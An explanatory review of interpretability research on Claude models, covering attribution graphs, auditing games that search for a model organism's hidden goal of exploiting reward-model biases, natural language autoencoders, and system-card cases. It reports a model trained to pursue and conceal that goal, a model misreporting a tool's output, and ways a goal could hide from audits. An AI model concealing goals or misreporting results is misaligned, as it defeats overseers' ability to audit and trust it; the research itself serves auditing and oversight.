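A constantly active feature could also represent information the model has about itself that doesn't drive its behavior. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already been through its normal chat training before it was trained on the fictional documents, which are about AI assistants and how companies train them, so it may have immediately connected the biases with its own role as an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues instead think the link "most likely" formed during fine-tuning, as the model learned to pursue the goal, but this is a guess because they report results only for the finished model.

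Running the same 100 prompts through the model after it had read the documents but before fine-tuning would help settle this. At that stage, the model knew about the biases but followed them no more than an ordinary Haiku did, within the margin of error. If the feature was already active in every conversation, its constant activity reflects knowledge of the biases. If it became constantly active only later, the case for a link with the goal is much stronger.

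The inhibition results are better evidence because they connect the features to what the model does. But the researchers chose the prompts because they already knew which biases to expect. Lindsey had taken part in an earlier blind test of the same model and found the fictional documents before studying its circuits. The case study therefore shows that graphs can help explain a hidden goal once someone knows what it is, but it doesn't show whether interpretability can find one.

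### Looking for the goal blind

Marks and colleagues ran the blind test as an auditing game with four teams. The teams did not know the model's goal or how the model had acquired it. They had to explain why the model added verses about its own poems and list other behaviors with the same cause. To win, a team had to trace the verses to the model's knowledge of reward model (RM) biases and identify more than 90 percent of those biases.

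Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 came from the fictional world. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send the model prompts.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Found the goal | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Found the goal | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Found the goal | 10 |
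| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The winning teams' times run until they discovered the fictional documents, after which the rest was easy. Team 1's time is that of one member, Lindsey, who gave the model a sentence describing an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through nearly 200 of the most active features before finding one for reward model biases. Team 3 won without sparse autoencoders. It started the model's response with a fake private scratchpad, and the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 percent of the behaviors. But access did not guarantee success. A researcher with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 tried the game beforehand on a prototype model and failed after nine hours.

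None of the winning teams found the hidden goal with an attribution graph, and the success of SAEs is less impressive than it looks. Marks and colleagues later entered Team 1's sentence into an ordinary search by meaning, which used a small separate model and never looked inside the model under investigation. One of the fictional documents came up as the 20th result. SAEs did have an advantage in other cases. For instance, a conversation containing a chocolate recipe was enough to find RM biases with SAEs, but usually not with the search. The four teams differed in size and skill, so the game is weak evidence about which method is best.

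*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won only 13 percent of the time and tended to get stuck on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 percent.

### A second model organism

All these results come from one model that few outsiders could examine. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same fictional documents but replaced the later stages with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The new model also exploited held-out biases, but the evidence for a general goal is weaker in one respect. When news articles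 described new biases, Llama was only slightly more likely to follow those attributed to reward models than those attributed to others, and the difference could be noise. In the Haiku version, that gap had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

When Marks and colleagues had the Haiku model complete a third-person description of an assistant's strange behavior, it revealed information about reward model biases in 11.4 percent of samples. The same method hardly ever worked on Llama after training against confessions.

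Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with an SAE that someone else had trained on the original Llama, without the fictional documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the Assistant's turn, they found one that was also active where the model gave a country's population for no reason, recommended films or told people to vote, and on descriptions of the Oxford study. This suggests that an SAE can be useful even if it wasn't trained on the fictional documents. But in the original Llama the same feature responds to chemistry, machine learning and other technical text, so an auditor could easily have passed over it. The researchers did not run an auditing game or report the effect of suppressing the feature.

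### Reading the goal without the training data

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied the Haiku model again with a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns the model's activity at a single token into a few short passages of text. The other tries to reconstruct the activity from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. An auditor can read the text directly, but it sometimes includes false details.

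The researchers trained the NLA on general data without the fictional documents, but both copies started from the model organism, so they had its knowledge of the Oxford study in their weights. As training went on, the NLA's descriptions mentioned RM biases more often and sometimes named the study, even when the prompt was a general question about hidden goals. In successful audits, these mentions appeared most often at the token that opens the Assistant's turn. This agrees with what Lindsey and colleagues had found using features, but neither result establishes when the link formed.

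The auditors were AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. To win, an agent's report had to establish that the model knew of its biases as a documented phenomenon; listing strange behaviors was not enough. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with no access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3 percent of the time when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the game a "toy model of misalignment" and says it interprets the results cautiously.

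Team 4 had failed under similar conditions, so this is progress on the hardest version of the game, though more than five in six audits still failed. The 13 percent that agents achieved in 2025 isn't a fair comparison, because those agents used a different model and could search training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs also helped agents that had all the training data, but not agents that had only the pretraining text. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. SAEs trained on general data didn't reliably help in any of these conditions. They had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those biases.

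The people who built the agents' tools knew the goal, although the agents did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because Lindsey and colleagues had already found an RM-bias feature there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have to choose a layer without such an earlier finding.

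## What can the graphs miss, and how have they fared since?

The published case studies all come from the quarter or so of prompts for which Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph. They describe these examples as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in some context but not of how common it is. The sample also leans towards mechanisms that the CLT can capture. When they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found features for a planned rhyme in only about half the poems. They couldn't tell whether Claude had improvised the rest or the CLT lacked the right features.

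This selection is less of a problem for the experiments. The researchers tried to pick their cases before running the inhibition tests, so they weren't choosing cases whose tests had already worked.

### Gaps in the graph

Some gaps are visible in the graphs as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Claude refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could see the refusal features but not what had activated them. The CLT probably works poorly on text so unlike its training data, and auditors will often want to examine unusual text.

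Graphs can also have gaps that nothing in them indicates. A graph contains only active features, but a model may act as it does because something has suppressed a feature. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default and are switched off by features for well-known names. If Claude invents facts about someone, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were off, but a standard graph omits them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", which required a good guess about what to compare. The same problem could arise if a model hid a goal by suppressing whatever would lead it to reveal it.

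Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Larger CLTs had even narrower features, so enlarging the CLT to reduce its errors makes this problem worse. Merging features into supernodes by hand works around the problem, but it probably loses information, and it makes it hard to tell whether the same mechanism is at work on another prompt.

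The labels may be wrong too, and nobody can check a label like "deception" as completely as the researchers could check labels in arithmetic. There, they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in labels based on example texts alone. For example, they had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9.

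### Which inhibition results count?

Inhibition experiments are the main safeguard against a misleading graph, but some of their results are guaranteed to agree with it. The researchers hold the altered MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen cutoff layer, which prevents indirect effects before that layer. Any feature before the cutoff therefore changes by exactly the amount its direct edges imply. If the "Texas" features sit before the cutoff and weaken when the researchers suppress "Dallas", that result comes from the same calculation as the edge and doesn't test it independently.

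After the cutoff, the graph's prediction can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the predicted effect, or because a chain of several steps in the graph does not exist in the model. The output always comes after the cutoff, so in the Dallas experiment Claude's switch to Albany and Sacramento is stronger evidence for the graph than the drop in "Texas".

Even the output tests are coarse. The researchers usually intervene on a whole supernode at once and check only the direction of the effect. They also try several cutoff layers and use the one with the largest effect.

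In broader checks, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Across pairs of features, the two had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a short stretch of a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

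### How reassuring is a clean result?

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using graphs to audit models for deception or covert goals, but they warn against exaggerating how ready the method is. They say they may "get lucky" and catch a problem, but the method could very easily miss the computation that matters. If a developer used it in a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough to deploy), finding nothing should reduce the estimated danger only slightly.

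Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and an audit would catch a dangerous mechanism a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing,

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.077$$

The estimate falls from 10 percent to 7.7 percent. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and it can't be inferred from the success rate of a quarter across ordinary prompts, because a dangerous mechanism might be much harder to trace than the one for recalling a state capital.

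### Why does a model look at the hint?

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the cosine graph can't show why Claude attended to the user's 4. In other cases, this omission leaves almost nothing of interest in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude in which year World War II ended and offered three options, with 1945 as (B). The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how Claude picked out the right year.

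Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing part. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which scores every earlier position to decide how much to draw on it. The score depends on the residual stream at the current position, $x_q$, and at the earlier one, $x_k$. If features make up most of each stream, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

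$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the current position, $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the earlier one, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's fixed matrix. A large term means that this pair of features makes the head attend to the earlier position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they can trace an edge to the heads that carry it and then to the features that determined where those heads attended.

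For the question about the war, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. These heads tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Error nodes hid much of how Claude had worked out that 1945 was correct.

In another case, Claude was asked to check whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the stated color fitted, and others did so when it clashed. There was no clear sign that Claude first recalled the color of bananas and then compared it with the stated one. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

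Claude may have attended to the 4 in the cosine problem because the user had endorsed it, or merely because it was a number in a suitable place. These explanations have different implications for safety, but Kamath and colleagues did not return to the problem. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) came closer to examining pressure from the prompt, with a preliminary study of how a harmful framing affects answers to multiple-choice questions.

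The new method has drawbacks. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so Kamath and colleagues kept the routes manageable by replacing the CLT with sparse autoencoders at every layer and tracing one layer at a time. But the steps through the MLP layers are then no longer linear, and an edge may describe only that exact prompt. Positions also compete for a head's attention, and the method doesn't automatically identify why the head attended less to some than to others.

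### When the copy skips a step

A CLT can also reproduce a model's results through different steps. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in their "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" example. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so if it happens in the original model, the graph omits part of the computation.

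With a production model, nobody knows the true circuit, so such a suspicion is hard to confirm. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) instead uses a toy model whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares the members of each pair:

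$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so exactly one of e and f is 1 when a and b differ, and both are 0 when they match. The same goes for g and h. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and i is 1, meaning true. If either pair had matched, the sum inside the brackets would have been zero or less, and i would have been 0.

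The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them were each active for one of the four inputs that make the statement true, and wrote both the middle values and the final answer. A graph based on this CLT would run straight from the inputs to the answer, even though erasing e in the example above would change i from 1 to 0 in the toy model. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, trained on the same data, kept the two steps separate.

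The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. For each feature, the penalty increases with the length of its decoder weights, joined into one long vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a vector of length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four features that each write to one layer at the same strength have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, using it to write the later results too adds less to the penalty than activating more features.

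The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders with matched training had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas with ordinary transcoders it built up steadily across the model. However, the two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different projects, so differences in training could explain some of the gap.

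The researchers also traced how Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software license, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell". A similar intervention also changed the verb form in an invented license. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph. That graph looked like pure memorization, while the ordinary transcoder graph looked like general grammar with a small memorized correction.

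Critics have asked whether the toy result matters, since a single layer can compute the function. The researchers reply that a CLT is supposed to reveal how the model reaches its answer, and an accurate lookup table doesn't. A stronger objection is that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the toy experiment didn't test. The license example could also reflect one missing feature rather than a general tendency. The researchers concede that lookup tables may be impractical in a large model with far more than 16 inputs, and that in Gemma the CLT could be right and the ordinary transcoders wrong.

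If CLTs do tend to drop middle steps, the 2025 findings most at risk are those that depend on a step being absent. One is that Claude did no real calculation when it claimed to use a calculator. Another is the "hardwired" path to chocolate, which seemed to bypass the RM-bias features. A CLT that skipped a step would also produce a direct path. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" is open to the same doubt. Steps that appeared in a graph are safer if changing them also changed the model's output. Dropped steps don't explain why replacing "Texas" with "California" makes Claude answer "Sacramento", or why suppressing the division by 5 moves its answer away from 0.8.

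### Two investigations of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports using attribution graphs to investigate a production model before its release. In one case, researchers gave Claude a tool that returned 492 for a math problem whose answer is 491, and Claude said the tool had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers asked whether Claude was deliberately lying.

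The graph showed that Claude had already calculated the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When Claude reported the result, a feature for numbers ending in 92, active on the tool's output, promoted 492, and a feature for numbers ending in 91, active on the user's question, promoted 491. The second feature had the stronger effect, so Claude reported 491. Anthropic concludes that Claude gave the false report because it attended to its earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive.

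The deception features became active on the words after "491". The researchers also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe in words what another copy's internal activity represents. It is similar to the natural language autoencoders used on the hidden-goal model. At the token after "491", one of the oracle's descriptions was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers let Claude write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic interprets these results to mean that Claude recognized the discrepancy only after making the false report.

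Someone reading only the features would have thought the model was lying, and the graph helped separate what caused the answer from what followed it. But Anthropic reports no inhibition experiment for this case, and the claim that deception played no part again depends on something being absent from a graph. The system card also doesn't explain why the model gave the earlier answer instead of the tool's.

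The other case arose during training. Claude repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24, but kept writing 48. It complained that "a demon has possessed me" and finally answered 48. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it when the training data contained a wrong answer. Here, training had rewarded Claude for answering 48. The graph traced that answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while Claude read the problem, which suggests that Claude had memorized the answer.

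As in the cosine problem, Claude had an answer before it began to reason. This time its reasoning contradicted the answer, so a reader could see that something was wrong without a graph, but the graph helped find the source. An activation oracle applied to a token in the problem also gave 48 as the "standard answer", and both results are consistent with the known error in the training data. The oracle's result is weaker support than it seems, because the oracle started as an early version of the same model and might have learned the wrong answer itself.

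Both investigations built their graphs with crosscoders rather than CLTs. Crosscoders are related networks that reconstruct the model's activity at several layers together, whereas CLTs reconstruct the outputs of its MLP layers. The tests of CLTs therefore don't directly support or undermine these graphs, although features that span layers could allow similar shortcuts.

### A move to other tools

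In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues called their method a stepping stone and expected to publish significantly different methods. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, Anthropic studied a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, using sparse autoencoder features and found the causally important ones with gradients. Gradients estimate how much a small change in a feature would change the output, so they can identify influential features without mapping a whole circuit.

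The aims of the field have changed as well. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into components and tracing how these interact, and attribution graphs are part of that effort. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of bad behavior.

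This is partly because written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so internal methods have more to find. One newer tool is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. It is far simpler than an attribution graph because it uses a single linear map at each layer, but it lists concepts without showing which of them led to the others.
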